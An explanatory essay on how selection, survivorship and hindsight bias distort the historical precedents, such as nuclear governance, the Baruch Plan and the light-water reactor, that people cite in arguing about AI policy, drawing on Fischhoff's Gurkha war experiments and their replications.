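# Hindsight, survivorship and selection bias in the technology precedents used to argue about AI

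## How the choice of past cases can mislead

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite precedents, meaning past technologies, events or policies that they treat as evidence of what will happen or what will work now. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the successful creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a historical precedent for regulating technology, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The IAEA inspects nuclear programmes and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Other common examples are the atomic bomb, the Apollo moon landings, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The cases people cite are rarely typical. Most became famous largely because of how they turned out, so they are a poor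 guide to how such things usually turn out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of such an argument roughly like this: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. In Altman's argument, S is nuclear technology, T is AI, and Q is that an international agency can help to govern it. One case shows only that Q can happen. How likely Q is for T depends on how often Q occurred in the other cases that resemble T about as closely as S does, and the argument leaves those cases out.

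### The terms

A reference class is the group of past cases that someone takes a new case to belong to. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in that class. For a restaurant that opens next month, the class might be every restaurant that opened in the same city in the past ten years, and the base rate of failure would be the share that closed within three years. Somebody else could use all small businesses, or only restaurants on that street, and get a different number. The choice is wider still for AI, which has something in common with weapons, consumer products and general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

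Selection bias is error that arises when a case's chance of getting into the sample depends on something related to the answer sought. A pollster who asks people in a railway station how they travel to work will conclude that nearly everyone takes the train. Survivorship bias is the form of this error that arises when only the cases that lasted or succeeded are visible. The average past return of the investment funds on sale today overstates the return of funds in general, because many of the bad ones have closed. Selecting on the dependent variable means choosing cases because they show the result one wants to explain, which leaves no cases without that result for comparison. Someone who studies ten companies that grew very fast and notices that all ten had stubborn founders cannot tell whether stubbornness helps, because companies that went bankrupt may have had stubborn founders too.

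A fair list of cases can still mislead a reader who knows how each one ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more predictable than it was beforehand. For example, the morning after an election, people remember having expected the winner. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whose experiments used a little-known war of 1814, coined the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. A reader who knows that a war broke out, for instance, sees every earlier quarrel as a step towards it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider could know. It leads people to rate a man's decision to drive home drunk as worse if he hits a cyclist than if he arrives safely, although the decision is the same.

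### Where a case can drop out

A technology or policy becomes a precedent only if somebody tries it, something happens, somebody records it, people remember it, and a writer cites it. Cases drop out at each stage.

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would control atomic energy. Talks with the Soviet Union failed by the end of that year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces this history. The episode is a precedent for how such negotiations can go, but no record can settle whether international control would have worked, because the plan never took effect. Likewise, if a government bans a technology before anyone uses it, there is no record of whether the technology would have been harmful or safe.

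Disasters that don't happen are hard to see and hard to score. President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired them, according to Vermeer (2024) in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND. Kennedy's prediction could be scored as a false alarm, or as a sound warning that led people to take precautions. Near misses are even harder to score, because they could well have ended in disaster and did not, partly by chance, and a tally of harms can't distinguish them from a quiet year.

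Gaps in the historical record can also mislead. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that their record is thin on the Soviet side, where historians have done less work, and that even for the United States they depend on what historians have chosen to explore. Organisations that closed down tend to leave worse archives than those that survived. Where a record does exist, it may give only the "first story", a quick account that explains an accident as someone's error, and omit the "second story", a deeper account of the conditions that made the error likely.

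People forget some of the recorded cases, and writers then choose from those they remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the presentation of an analogical argument as "always partisan", because advocates emphasize the similarities and critics the differences. Early debate about nanotechnology relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms, according to *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of metaphors for AI. New materials that never caused trouble are of little use in such a debate, however many there have been.

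### One hundred feared technologies

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people once feared 100 technologies, and 20 of them went on to do serious harm, a base rate of 20%. Writers cite each harmful technology with probability 0.9, because it makes a vivid warning, and each of the others with probability 0.1. On average, they cite 20 × 0.9 = 18 harmful technologies and 80 × 0.1 = 8 others. A reader who collects every precedent in the literature finds 26, of which 18, or 69%, did serious harm.

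All of those citations are accurate, but reading more does not help. With 1,000 feared technologies in the same proportions, the reader would find 260 cases, 180 of them harmful. That is still 69%, but the reader would be more confident in it.

Anyone who knew the two probabilities could undo the distortion by dividing each count by the chance that a case of its kind had of getting cited. That gives 18 / 0.9 = 20 harmful technologies and 8 / 0.1 = 80 quiet ones, and 20 out of 100 is the true base rate. In fact the ratio of the two probabilities is enough. The true odds of harm are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Citation multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which gives 2.25, the same as 18 to 8. To get back to the truth one divides by 9. The catch is that nobody knows the ratio for real technologies, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. Here is what the same 26 precedents imply under different guesses:

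| Assumed ratio of citation probabilities, harmful to quiet | Base rate of harm implied by 18 cases in 26 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 69% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 20 | 10% |

A ratio of 9 can arise from smaller biases that multiply across three stages. If a harmful technology is slightly more than twice as likely as a quiet one to enter the record, to stay in memory once recorded, and to be chosen as an example once remembered, the combined ratio is about 9. The bias can also run the other way. A writer who wants to show that alarm is usually foolish might cite quiet cases with probability 0.9 and harmful ones with probability 0.1. The same history would then produce 72 quiet cases and 2 harmful ones, a harm rate of about 3%. Dividing by the chance of appearing cannot correct for technologies that nobody tried, because their chance of appearing with an outcome is zero.

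A sampling frame, a list of all the eligible cases from which a sample is drawn, would reveal the probabilities. Medicine sometimes has one. Companies that wanted approval for antidepressants in the United States had to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the regulator knew about trials that journals never published. For 12 drugs approved between 1987 and 2004, companies registered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. In all, 23 of the 74 trials had no published results, according to *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*.

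Of the 38 positive trials, 37 (97%) were published, compared with 14 of the other 36 (39%). A doctor who read only journals would have seen 37 positive trials out of 51, or 73%, when the true share was 51% of all 74 trials. This comparison understates the bias because it uses the FDA's verdicts throughout, and some of the published articles reported their analyses selectively. Still, positive trials were only about 2.5 times as likely to be published as the others, in a field with regulators and peer review.

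Even without a register, scientists can sometimes estimate the missing probabilities. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, proposed two methods, one using systematic replications of published experiments and the other using collections of studies of a single question. They applied these methods to research on experimental economics, psychology, minimum wages and de-worming programmes. Both methods need many comparable results, but nobody can repeat the invention of the atomic bomb to produce them. For technology, choosing the cases by a fixed rule before looking at the outcomes is therefore more promising.

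### What writers on AI cite

The Institute for Law & AI catalogued 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool, electricity and nuclear weapons. Many of these, such as an alien, have no track record and so are not precedents. Among those that have one, nuclear technology stands out, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work, and included only pieces that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and made recommendations. Because every work had to draw on the nuclear domain, the sample cannot show how often writers prefer this precedent to others. Hatz relies on other reviews to judge that nuclear models appear dominant, particularly in proposals about global catastrophe and international security.

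"The nuclear precedent" covers several different precedents. Some of the 43 works concern the years just before and after the first bomb, while others concern deterrence, the IAEA, arms control treaties, the licensing of power stations or the law on who pays for a reactor accident. Early works tended to look at the 1940s, while more recent ones look more often at the treaties and agencies that came later. Writers who pick the same years do not always draw the same lesson. On secrecy, Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep fission research quiet before any bomb existed, had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that even the security of the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos would not keep rivals far behind. Zaidi and Dafoe thought secrecy could itself do harm by damaging deliberation and trust.

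Several of these writers acknowledge how little one case can prove. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the period they study as, to some extent, a single observation, in which one large shock to the decision process could have produced a different ending. They therefore sensibly put little weight on the ending and look instead at how people reacted to information and formed beliefs along the way. They say they chose nuclear technology over aviation, chemical weapons or the internet because people recognised its power at once, many saw it as a threat to human existence, and it set off a rich debate about international control. Those are good reasons for a study of how such debates go, but they also make the case unusual, because most new technologies arrive without these features.

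Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is somewhat more hopeful. Hatz cites Ord as saying that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Ord does warn that the process was "complex and stochastic" and might not go the same way twice. But Ord also calls the bomb "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it and one can compare where each got stuck. Five attempts are better evidence than one about questions such as which steps towards a bomb were hardest. They don't help establish how often a feared technology leads to catastrophe, because all five programmes pursued the same technology in the same war.

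Vermeer examined four analogues: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. They were chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance, and also because they differ from one another in important ways. Altman had suggested something like the IAEA, for example, and calls for a moratorium on some AI research echoed earlier calls to suspend genetic experiments. Vermeer therefore drew the cases from comparisons already in circulation, after earlier stages of selection had taken place. That suits a study meant to check whether popular comparisons hold up, and Vermeer uses them conditionally. Nuclear governance may be a useful model if AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The internet may be a useful model if AI poses minimal risk. If AI is dangerous but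 cheap to build, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering and urges caution about the way governments handled encryption.

The weakness of Vermeer's comparison is that it has only four cases. Nuclear technology is the only one with lastingly high barriers to entry, and encryption is the only one without physical assets to control, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those traits from the effects of everything else peculiar to each technology. Vermeer notes in a footnote that automated vehicles, a possible additional case, might also fit the description that led to the nuclear model, but leaves them for later work. The study ends by quoting the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

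Official reports also use precedents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on internet governance, consumer products and energy policy, including the way tobacco and oil companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. It states that it is not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives or that AI will follow the same path. That disclaimer is fair, but the selection still matters, because an industry that had been honest at the same stage would have left no scandal to study. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, matches recent failures of AI governance with older ones in fields such as finance, public health and export controls. Adding historical examples from outside AI raised the accuracy with which a system sorted unfamiliar cases by type from 0.75 to 0.83. This is decent evidence that governance goes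 wrong in recurring ways, but comparing failures only with other failures cannot show how often it goes wrong.

### Evidence and ideas

Some uses of a precedent don't need a representative sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates analogy as an aid to discovery from analogy as justification. In one of its examples, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms in 1934 when one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed it. The single resemblance was enough reason to run the tests, but it would have been a very weak reason to prescribe the drug without them. A doctor relying on it alone would have wanted to know how many compounds curl tails but don't relieve pain.

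Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on similar lines. Critics say that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful, because AI is software, is built by private companies, and has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that many of the 43 works use the analogy in ways that do not require close similarity. It supplies warnings and concepts. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one power from seeking dominance. The analogy also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body, which makes a proposal of that size for AI look less absurd. Hatz thinks even the differences can help, since people learn something by finding out why a nuclear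 policy would not work for AI.

A concept or policy option seems no worse for having come from an unusual case. Warnings are more mixed, because some depend on how often something happens. One failure is enough to show that a plan which locks in one country's lead can look unfair to its rivals, a lesson that some of the 43 works take from the Baruch Plan. But the claim that such plans generally fail is about a rate, and the Baruch Plan is only one observation. It is also weak evidence for that claim, because Zaidi and Dafoe judge its failure overdetermined, with mistrust and conflicting interests around the world already pulling the United States and the Soviet Union apart.

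Drawing ideas from too few sources can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an unproductive analogy can become entrenched by leading researchers to produce data that fit it. Several of the works in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium, the physical thing to count and control. That comparison may be right, but it is also the first idea that would occur to someone who had started from uranium. Some of the same literature points out that chips are harder to detect and that a trained model, once released, has no nuclear parallel.

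A biased choice of past cases does the most damage when a precedent is used to support a probability, as in "feared technologies usually turn out fine", or a claim that some policy works. Altman uses the IAEA to make the second kind of claim. As Vermeer sums up the record, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and far fewer states have built them than Kennedy feared. Yet Atoms for Peace, the American initiative behind the agency, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, even as it produced much of the system that now restrains that spread. Crediting the agency with the good result would require a rough idea of how many states would have built bombs without it. It would also require knowing how other international bodies fared with other technologies, including the bodies that governments proposed but never set up.

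## The 1814 Gurkha war experiment and the sense of inevitability

Even a complete set of past cases would leave the problem of hindsight bias, and the classic evidence for it comes from a war few people have heard of. In November 1814 the British in India began a campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the northern frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the ground suited their tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, the troops suffered from heat and cold, and nearly all the commanders met with minor defeats. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students about 150 words on this campaign, taken from a history book and cut off before the end. (The British won.)

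### One war with four endings

Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence giving a different "true" outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. Three of these endings were therefore false. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, based on the passage, with the figures adding up to 100%.

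These are the averages for 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, 20 to a group:

| Outcome | Estimate from students told nothing | Estimate from students told it happened | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

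The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of a British victory rose from 33.8 / 66.2 = 0.51 to 57.2 / 42.8 = 1.34, a factor of 2.6.

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, twice with the Gurkha passage, twice with an account of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and once with each of two case histories of people in therapy. Each run had four endings, which gives 24 comparisons. In all of them, people who were told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than people who had read no ending, and 22 of the 24 differences were statistically significant individually. The rises averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The largest was for the British victory, so quoting that figure alone means selecting a case by its result. That case looks less extreme when the change is measured in odds. The average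 odds ratio was 1.96, and the largest, 3.5, came from the Atlanta passage.

Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome seemed to people who weren't told the ending, the more being told it had happened multiplied its perceived odds. Some of that pattern is probably an artefact, because the average from the group that wasn't told the ending is used for both the starting odds and the denominator of the ratio. When chance pushes that average down, the starting odds fall and the ratio rises, whatever people really think.

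Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. "Creeping determinism", Fischhoff's name for the effect, is therefore a matter of degree, unlike the philosophical belief that whatever happens has to happen. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, an earlier report on the same experiments, points out that a philosophical determinist can believe that an event was bound to happen and still be surprised by it. Someone who shows creeping determinism may never have thought about free will, but finds that past events look as if they had been coming.

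The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking class, the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.8 among students who had read that the British won, 4.1 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.3 among those who had read no ending. Students who read of a British victory presumably thought the earlier defeats had taught the British how to win. Some facts, such as the governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkhas "once and for all", seemed relevant whatever the ending.

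### Setting the ending aside

In a second experiment, 80 students read the passages with an ending and tried to answer as they would have without it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than people who hadn't been told it. The average increase was 9.2 percentage points, not significantly less than the 10.8 in the first experiment.

The Gurkha passage hardly showed the effect this time. Students who were told of a British victory and tried to ignore it put its probability at 29.8%, against 29.4% for students who had read no ending. The average rise across the passage's four endings was only about 1 percentage point, compared with about 14 for the case history of a patient called George. Fischhoff could see no reason for the weak result except sampling error.

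In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not known the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed a probability for it that was, on average, 8.7 percentage points higher than the guesses of those who did not, and the rise appeared in 14 of 16 comparisons. For the British victory, the figure rose from 26.4% to 39.4%. The students who knew an ending credited others with foresight they did not have. Anyone judging whether officials or engineers should have seen something coming must likewise estimate how likely it seemed to people who did not know the outcome.

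People also misremember their own forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Events they had originally called very unlikely happened more often than their estimates implied, but they later remembered having called almost none of those events very unlikely.

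Fischhoff favours the explanation that people immediately fit an ending into everything else they know about a situation. This comes so naturally that they don't notice it, and they cannot easily undo it. Fischhoff's earlier report gives the example of Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer and model prisoner in Oregon who escaped while on an overnight pass in 1974. A local newspaper concluded that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Yet his good behaviour in prison had counted in his favour until he ran. The useful lesson for wardens is that they cannot predict escapes very well, and that a system of passes has to allow for this. Advising them to refuse passes to prisoners who are obviously going to escape would not help.

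### When a higher estimate is right

Fischhoff considers that the students may have been right to revise their estimates, since the outcome gave them new information. Suppose a judge knows of four earlier wars exactly like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then learns that they won a fifth. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory in the next such war rises from 2/4 (50%) to 3/5 (60%). If the judge had already known of 100 such wars, 50 of them Gurkha victories, the new one would raise the estimate only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. A rise of 10 points is therefore reasonable for someone who knew very little beforehand, as was the case for these students.

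Some psychologists regard hindsight bias as a natural by-product of learning. Blank, Musch and Pohl mention this view in *Hindsight Bias* (2007), an overview of the field, but say that surprisingly little research addresses it directly.

The defence works for predictions about the next war of the same kind. It may also cover the first experiment, because nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event, so nobody can show that 57% was wrong. Fischhoff concedes that point. The defence fails for the later experiments, in which participants had to estimate what people would say, or had said, without knowing the ending. Fischhoff had collected answers from people in that position, and the ending, however informative, could not change those answers.

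People who learn an outcome can reasonably raise their estimate of how often such things happen, though by less the more cases they already know. They can also reasonably change their view of which causes matter. If an army loses in the cold, the cold may well have mattered more than it seemed to. But the outcome is no evidence of what people at the time expected, and only weak evidence of what they could have worked out.

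The failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy is a reason to think somewhat worse of the chances of similar proposals, but it is not by itself a reason to think that the plan's drafters should have known it would fail. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined. They may be right, but they made that judgement knowing that the talks had collapsed. Checking it would require a counterfactual, a worked-out claim about what would have happened if some earlier condition had been different.

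### Repeating the experiments

In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff tested the same idea on scientific results. People often say that a finding was obvious and the study unnecessary. Slovic and Fischhoff described the designs of several experiments to readers, telling some the results and asking others to consider the same results as a possibility. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to hold up if the experiment were repeated.

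In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated experiments from both lines of work. They ran Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and 0.60 is fairly large for psychology. They repeated the 1977 study with 608 participants and found d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

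In a preregistered study, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and failed to replicate its result. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12. The reported 95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is far from symmetric around 0.12, so one of those numbers may be a misprint. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but Pinto, like Seda and colleagues, combined the replication with questions about depressive symptoms and reported the null result in almost the same words. If the two share data, anyone who counts two failures against one success is counting one study twice.

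It is not clear why Chen's result and Seda's differ. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because even the top of Seda's interval is well below 0.60. The choice of passage might matter, since Fischhoff's own second experiment found an effect of about 1 point with the Gurkha passage and 14 with the George passage, and a replication that relied on a weak passage would find little. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave the Gurkha passage to American students, asked them to answer as if they had not known who won, and found a rise of about 10 points, so the choice of passage can't fully explain the difference. Language and population might also matter, which could be tested by giving the same materials to people in both countries.

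Other research mostly supports the effect. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found it when people recalled their own earlier estimates and when they imagined not knowing the outcome. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń) found, across ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people, that those who learned of a harmful outcome thought harm had been more probable than those who learned of a neutral one. This finding bears directly on technologies that people remember for their accidents. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies have found the bias in many kinds of experimental and real-world settings.

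Hartmut Blank, who helped write the 2007 overview, has become more doubtful about hindsight bias. In a 2026 study that Rubin quotes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results now seemed. The answers had no relation to whether the presenters had registered their predictions beforehand (a correlation of −0.01), and they concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The evidence seems too thin for that conclusion, because the study didn't measure what the presenters had expected. It shows that registering a prediction didn't change how expected a result felt afterwards, but not whether that feeling was accurate.

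The effect looks real but varies too much for a simple correction. If knowing the outcome always doubled its apparent odds, a reader who now thinks some invention had a 70% chance of succeeding could halve the odds, from 2.33 to about 1.17, and settle on 54%. But the measured effects range from almost nothing to more than a tripling of the odds, and they come from students reading short passages about matters they cared little about, so the 54% would be a guess.

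### Considering the opposite

Telling people about hindsight bias does not eliminate it. Fischhoff's retrospective reports that warnings have no discernible effect, and Blank and colleagues had earlier described the warnings' success as limited. The usual recommendation is to think of ways things could have gone differently. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have produced the opposite one, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

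Asking people to list more ways an event could have turned out differently can increase hindsight bias. In one of their two experiments, Sanna and colleagues told students that either the British or the Gurkhas had won, and asked some of them to list two or ten ways the other side could have won. Students who had read no ending gave the side in question a 48% chance of winning. Those who knew it had won and listed nothing gave it 58%. The estimate was 54% among students who listed two alternatives and 68% among those who tried to list ten.

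Sanna and colleagues think people judge by how hard it feels to come up with alternatives. Someone who struggles to find a seventh way for the Gurkhas to win concludes that there weren't many. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this with experiments on a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve alternatives increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was in the opposite direction.

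The evidence for listing only two is weaker than it looks. The 54% estimate did not differ significantly from the 48% given by people who knew no ending, which might suggest that the exercise removed the bias, but it also did not differ significantly from the 58% given by those who listed nothing. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or made a useless exercise look successful.

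In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) found little hindsight bias in two experiments, one with 112 online workers and one with 166 psychology students. All participants had to explain an alternative result before giving their ratings, and Munnich and colleagues speculate that this removed the bias. It may have, but neither experiment included a group that skipped this step, so they can't show whether it did.

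A different approach is to help people reconstruct how things looked at the time, which Fischhoff's retrospective says "might help". Salmen and colleagues found some support for this: people lowered their estimates when they were told to judge in foresight after being told to judge in hindsight. For the history of a technology, the best material is whatever people wrote down before the outcome, such as forecasts, budgets, minutes and records of investors' bets. President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons turned out wrong, but it is useful because it shows that an informed person once thought a very different world likely. A memoir written in 1990 would be much less useful, for the reason given in the Nixon study.

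### Histories of technology

Historians had noticed the problem long before psychologists measured it. Fischhoff quotes Georges Florovsky's remark that a tendency toward determinism is "somehow implied in the method of retrospection itself". R. H. Tawney complained that historians make an existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and pushing the defeated ones into the background. The students did something very similar when they rated the facts of the Gurkha war.

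Herbert Butterfield named a related habit, Whig history, in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The name comes from the Whigs, the English party that favoured Parliament over the crown. Butterfield criticised historians who sorted people in the past into friends and enemies of progress, and who took progress to mean whatever led to the present. Whig history differs from hindsight bias because it includes approval of the result. A historian who regrets the victory of the petrol car can still show hindsight bias by wrongly thinking it was certain. But both habits lead historians to treat the losing side as an obstacle rather than as something that could have won, and popular histories of technology are prone to both because they tend to run from one successful invention to the next.

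*I knew it all along*, a dissertation that includes four studies of hindsight bias, found that authors with more of the bias wrote more distorted accounts, and that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's own bias. A writer on AI who learns about the atomic bomb from a popular history may therefore also adopt the historian's sense of inevitability.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a working rule against hindsight bias, that historians should explain successful and failed designs in the same way. Saying that a design won because it worked better is not a full explanation, because people may have disagreed about what working meant, and the historian knows whose view prevailed.

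Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual machine had an enormous front wheel. The pedals turned that wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. It was fast but easy to fall from. Athletic young men liked it partly because riding it took nerve, while many women and older men thought it too dangerous to use. In 1879 Harry Lawson patented a lower bicycle with a chain driving the back wheel, much closer to the modern design, but it sold poorly. The air-filled tyre was introduced in 1888 to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider much of a problem. They adopted it once riders using it started winning races, and the low "safety" bicycle with air tyres soon replaced the high-wheeler.

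Several groups of bicycle buyers wanted different things, and a tyre succeeded for a reason its first users had not had in mind. A different design might have won, or the same one might have won later. This is easy to miss when the history is told backwards from the outcome, because the engineers then seem to have been working towards an obvious answer, with the high wheel as a detour.

The rule of treating winners and losers alike has limits. The cycling historian Nick Clayton objected in 2002 that Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor secondary sources and got parts of the story wrong. The safety bicycle also had a mechanical advantage, because its chain and gears let a small wheel cover as much ground per turn of the pedals as a large one. This removed the main reason for seating the rider so high. The advantage didn't depend on who was buying, and it makes something like the safety bicycle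 look likely, though not its date or the route to it. A historian can follow the rule without concluding that the contest was even, but needs enough evidence about the losers to explain them. For bicycles, much of that evidence survives because museums and patent offices kept many of the failed designs.

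## Testing inevitability with the light-water reactor and the atomic bomb

Good records survive of the reactor designs that lost, as they do for bicycles, and the light-water reactor's success depended more on circumstance than the safety bicycle's did. Most nuclear power stations today use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Ordinary water also absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium. In the 1950s engineers had other designs to choose from. Britain and France built reactors that used gas as the coolant and graphite to slow the neutrons. Canada used heavy water, which absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor can run on natural uranium. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors "seemed poised to dominate", according to Nuclear Engineering International's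 *Pressuring light water*.

### From submarines to power stations

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces light water's success largely to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor program, wanted a compact, reliable engine quickly, and pressurized water suited that purpose. Fuel costs, which matter a good deal to an electricity company, mattered little in a submarine. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The second, the *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled with liquid sodium, but it leaked, and the navy replaced it with a light-water reactor.

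The American government also wanted to show the world a peaceful use of nuclear energy. According to Cowan, as summarised in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, the political value of doing this quickly outweighed the value of finding the most efficient design. The quickest way was to adapt the navy's reactor design. Rickover's organisation oversaw the first large civilian station in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which started up in December 1957. The government helped to pay for early stations and supplied enriched uranium from plants it had built for weapons. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but they gained experience that the makers of other designs didn't have.

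Another design could have won only if something in this sequence had gone differently. If the sodium reactor had worked well and the *Nautilus* had leaked, the navy might have spent its money on sodium, and a civilian programme in a hurry might have adopted that design instead. If the US government had been willing to wait, it could have paid to bring several designs to the same stage before choosing. Removing the enriched uranium would be a much bigger change, because the United States had it as a result of the bomb. A country without enrichment plants had good reason to start with natural uranium, as Canada did.

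Cowan writes that experts consider light water inferior to other technologies. Puffert says, more cautiously, that other designs might have turned out better with as much development. Britain ran something like a test of this in the 1960s, when it chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over American light water. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* notes that critics have called that one of the worst decisions a British government ever made. This is only weak evidence against a better reactor having been readily available, because Britain was developing its design almost alone while a far larger industry improved light water. Heavy water did better than the British design, and Canada's nuclear stations still use it.

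### Ten buyers in two orders

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur modeled how an early lead can permanently settle a contest between two technologies, A and B. The model has two kinds of buyer, who arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order. R buyers prefer A and S buyers prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from experience.

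Some small numbers show how this works. Before any sales, R buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and S buyers value A at 8 and B at 10. Each sale adds 1 to the value of that technology for everyone who comes later, and a buyer who finds the two equal sticks with the old favourite. While A is one or two sales ahead, S buyers still choose B. Once A is three ahead, they get more from A. From then on everybody buys A, and every sale widens the lead. B can win in the same way. Here are ten buyers, five of each kind, arriving in one order and then in exactly the reverse order:

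| Arrival | First order: buyer and choice | A's lead | Reverse order: buyer and choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R buys A | 1 | R buys A | 1 |
| 2 | R buys A | 2 | S buys B | 0 |
| 3 | S buys B | 1 | S buys B | −1 |
| 4 | R buys A | 2 | S buys B | −2 |
| 5 | R buys A | 3 | S buys B | −3 |
| 6 | S buys A | 4 | R buys B | −4 |
| 7 | S buys A | 5 | R buys B | −5 |
| 8 | S buys A | 6 | S buys B | −6 |
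| 9 | S buys A | 7 | R buys B | −7 |
| 10 | R buys A | 8 | R buys B | −8 |

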